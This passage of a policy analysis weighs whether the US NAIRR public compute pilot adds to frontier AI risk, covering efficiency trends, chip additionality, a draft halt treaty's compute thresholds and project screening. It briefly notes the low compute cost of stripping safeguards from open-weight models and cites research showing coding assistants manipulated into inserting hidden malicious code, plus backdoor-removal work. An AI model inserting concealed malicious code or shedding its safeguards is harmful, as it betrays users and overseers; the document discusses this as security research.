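Those better methods also help the small cluster. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, a developer could match the result of today's 770-day run in about 128 days if they started a year from now, and in about 21 days if they started in two years.

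| Machines, all devoted to one run | With today's methods | With methods one year newer | With methods two years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot in 2024, including Summit | 770 days | 128 days | 21 days |
| The same pilot without Summit | 17 years | 2.8 years | 171 days |
| 4,000 Nvidia GB200 chips | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| Solstice, a planned federal machine | 12 days | 2 days | 8 hours |
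| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 2 days | 7 hours | 1 hour |

The third row shows a newer route into the program. According to Granted, selected teams can now get time on "thousands" of GB200s, so the row's figure of 4,000 chips is an assumption, as is the peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. Solstice is a Department of Energy project with 100,000 chips of the same generation, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. It would have the computing power of roughly 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet. Solstice is not part of the NAIRR, but neither was Summit until the department lent the pilot some of Summit's time. So the claim that public machines are too small to matter may not stay true for long.

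These times are too short in one respect, because they cover only the final run, which Denain and Wu found took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute. A team that ran all its own experiments on the 2024 pilot could need two decades. A team that used published methods could skip much of that work, but the leading labs keep many of their best methods secret, so a public team might not get the full sixfold gain. The pilot's machines were also spread across six centers, which would have made them hard to use for a single run.

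Safety advocates can't assume that every model below the threshold of 10^26 operations is harmless. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

Even as training becomes more efficient, a public cluster adds little to the danger of a race between developers, because the leaders can use the same methods on far more chips. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the 2024 pilot would need nearly three and a half years to match what OpenAI's fleet could do at the start, and OpenAI would have advanced further by then. But efficiency gains would eventually bring a fixed capability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, within reach of a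 cluster of any size. Whether the cluster adds to that danger depends on whether the public model would be more capable, or have weaker safeguards, than the models people could already download.

### Harm without a frontier-sized run

Modifying an open-weight model takes far less compute than training one. Training requires about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

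6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

One H100 at 40% utilization could supply that in about 30 hours, for roughly $75. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model does not need a government grant, so a public cluster adds almost nothing to that danger. It could matter more for large projects that make an open-weight model better at difficult work, such as finding security holes. A project of 10^23 operations would take about 70,000 H100 hours, or $175,000 at $2.50 an hour. Few academics could pay that themselves, but a public program could grant them the computing time.

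Publishing better training methods is a more serious route to harm, because the benefit grows with the number of chips other people own. The five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose a NAIRR project found a way to do the same work with 1% less compute, and all five adopted it. They would gain the equivalent of 61,000 chips, 12 times the pilot's original capacity. If the labs would have found the method themselves six months later, the project would have contributed the equivalent of 61,000 chips for half a year, still more than the whole pilot could supply in six years.

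The program's rules encourage this kind of spillover. Granted says results must be open and publishable, and researchers must make their products publicly available. Open publication is normally good for publicly funded science, and it lets other researchers check safety findings. The expected harm depends on a few projects on general training methods, and managers could identify many of these from their proposals.

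The pilot also trains people whom frontier labs may hire. Growing the AI workforce is one of its official goals, and according to NSF it had served 6,000 students by early 2026. Many of those students only took a course that used its machines, and most will probably never work on frontier models. A lab that does hire one would usually have filled the post with someone else, which reduces the effect. Some of the students will work on safety, in universities or in the labs. Training these students probably adds a little to capabilities research, but nobody has measured how much.

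### Whether public purchases add chips

All of this assumes that public compute adds to the total supply. When manufacturers already sell every advanced chip they can make, a government order may only move chips from one buyer to another. In that case, the program would have low additionality, meaning that most of its effect would have happened without it.

Someone who wants to slow AI down could welcome a public cluster that takes chips from the labs. *Just Compute*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and give academics and charities time on them. This would support useful research and slow frontier AI development by taking up part of a limited chip supply. In the comments, the proposal's author conceded that running a data center would probably be too much work. Renting cloud time instead might only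 displace other cloud customers, whereas owning the chips was meant to keep them from the labs.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let G be the number of chips the government buys, m the fraction that manufacturers produce only because of the order, and ℓ the fraction of the remaining chips that frontier labs would otherwise have bought. The labs then lose

(1 − m) × ℓ × G

chips. Suppose, with invented fractions, that a government buys 10,000 H100-equivalents, that a fifth are newly made and that half of the rest would have gone to the labs. The world gains 2,000 chips, the labs lose 4,000 and other customers lose 4,000. The five leading developers would be about 0.07% smaller. If all five grew as fast as OpenAI, whose capacity rose about seventeenfold in two years, they would make up the loss in roughly four hours.

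Buying chips for academics is therefore a very weak way to slow the frontier. The same arithmetic also weakens the objection to public compute, because most of the chips in this example would have done other AI work if the government had not bought them. A chip that moves from a private lab to a university will probably contribute less to the next frontier model, but its results are more likely to be public.

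The NAIRR pilot seems to have added very few chips. Many of its machines already belonged to NSF or the Department of Energy, so giving AI projects time on them mainly displaced other research, such as climate simulation. The pilot still gave most users compute they would not have bought themselves. It covers no other research costs and expects applicants to have funding already, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but most academic AI researchers have no cloud budget.

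NSF created the operations center while the CREATE AI Act was still awaiting a full House vote, so a group that endorsed only the bill has probably added little compute so far. Lobbying for funding could have added more. MacKenzie reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation says it has advocated for increased NAIRR funding. If that advocacy secured the whole $30 million and NSF spent it all on computing, it would buy 12 million GPU hours, or about 1,400 chips for a year. The group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the money because it would expand the pool of researchers who drive AI innovation, so he evidently does not think it sets back the group's aims.

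### The objection from supporters of a halt

People who want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI make a stricter objection. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a much more capable system, anything that brings it closer is harmful, however little it contributes. On this view, the pilot's small size relative to OpenAI's fleet doesn't justify it, because the same comparison would excuse almost any developer except the largest.

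The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that states this position precisely. Scher, whose proposal for an international monitoring body has similar aims, co-wrote it. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor.

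The 2024 pilot was about 300 times that cluster limit. At 40% utilization, it could have reached the 10^24 ceiling in eight days, or in two months without Summit. Even the Center for AI Safety's cluster, at about 80 H100s, is five times the limit. The treaty would allow such clusters but require their owners to register them and accept inspections.

Many of the pilot's projects could continue under the treaty. The Nobel laureate David Baker received 5,000 hours on a university supercomputer to expand his work, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. At typical speeds for that machine's chips, 5,000 hours amounts to less than 10^22 operations, below even the monitoring threshold. The sharper conflict is over research into training methods. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a run of 10^24 operations would match today's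 10^26 in a little over two and a half years, so a fixed ceiling would soon permit models as capable as those it was meant to ban. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. A public program that asks for open-source AI methods, and requires its users to publish them, would partly defeat that restriction.

Public compute could also make a halt harder to sustain politically. The NAIRR has supported teams in all 50 states. If Congress later considered strict limits on training, those teams might fear for their projects and ask their representatives to vote no. An advocate who expects to seek a halt within a few years should count this against public compute, although most NAIRR users would lose little under limits as high as 10^24 FLOP.

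Some advocates of a pause have also supported public compute. The Future of Life Institute organized the best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023 that asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked for public funding of technical safety research. Fifteen months later the institute recommended public options such as the NAIRR. PauseAI, a grassroots campaign, wants a treaty that would halt the training of general systems above GPT-4's level until developers can show the systems are safe. The halt would depend on what a developer trains, so it would apply equally to public and private machines.

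These positions are consistent if the public machine stays below the limit and its users work mainly on testing, but they become hard to reconcile when the same program offers a team thousands of GB200s. CSET estimates that even the 2024 pilot could have trained GPT-4 in 64 days at full speed, or 160 days at 40% utilization.

### Scale, screening and independent scrutiny

Supporters of public compute can reply that no single project gets the whole cluster. A limit on each project is a better safeguard than the cluster's total size, because managers can keep the limit in place as the cluster grows. A cap of 10^23 operations for ordinary awards would allow about 70,000 H100 hours, far more than most academics use. Managers would have to keep lowering the cap, since better methods each year would get more out of the same number of operations. They would also have to count repeat awards to the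 same team together.

Screening is light now. According to the NAIRR Pilot, applicants write at most three pages, which staff from several participating sites review. Users must be based in the United States, and Granted reports that the program publishes their names, affiliations and project summaries. This screening seems enough for a few thousand hours of protein modeling, but a team seeking thousands of the newest chips should face the kind of outside audit that Heim and Anderljung proposed for the largest users. The program's openness rule would also need an exception for results that are dangerous to publish.

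Someone who wanted to misuse AI would have little reason to apply for time on a public cluster, since they could rent a GPU privately without publishing their name. Screening is therefore more useful for catching well-meaning projects with dangerous results than for stopping criminals.

The remaining reply is that public compute lets people outside the labs examine AI systems. The pilot has produced some results of this kind. NSF reported that researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool, MalInstructCoder, and found that attackers could manipulate coding assistants into inserting malicious code while the assistants' output appeared normal. A University of Washington project studied how to remove backdoors from models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, the service for examining models' internal computations, is meant to let scientists probe and alter models with a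 trillion parameters, according to Antypas.

Academics can do much of this work without a large cluster. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs a terabyte of memory, and 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1.28 terabytes. That would leave little room to retrain the model, but a researcher could run it and study its internals. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. A supporter of a halt could therefore consistently ask the government to buy hundreds of small, separate clusters for universities while opposing a single machine with the same total number of chips.
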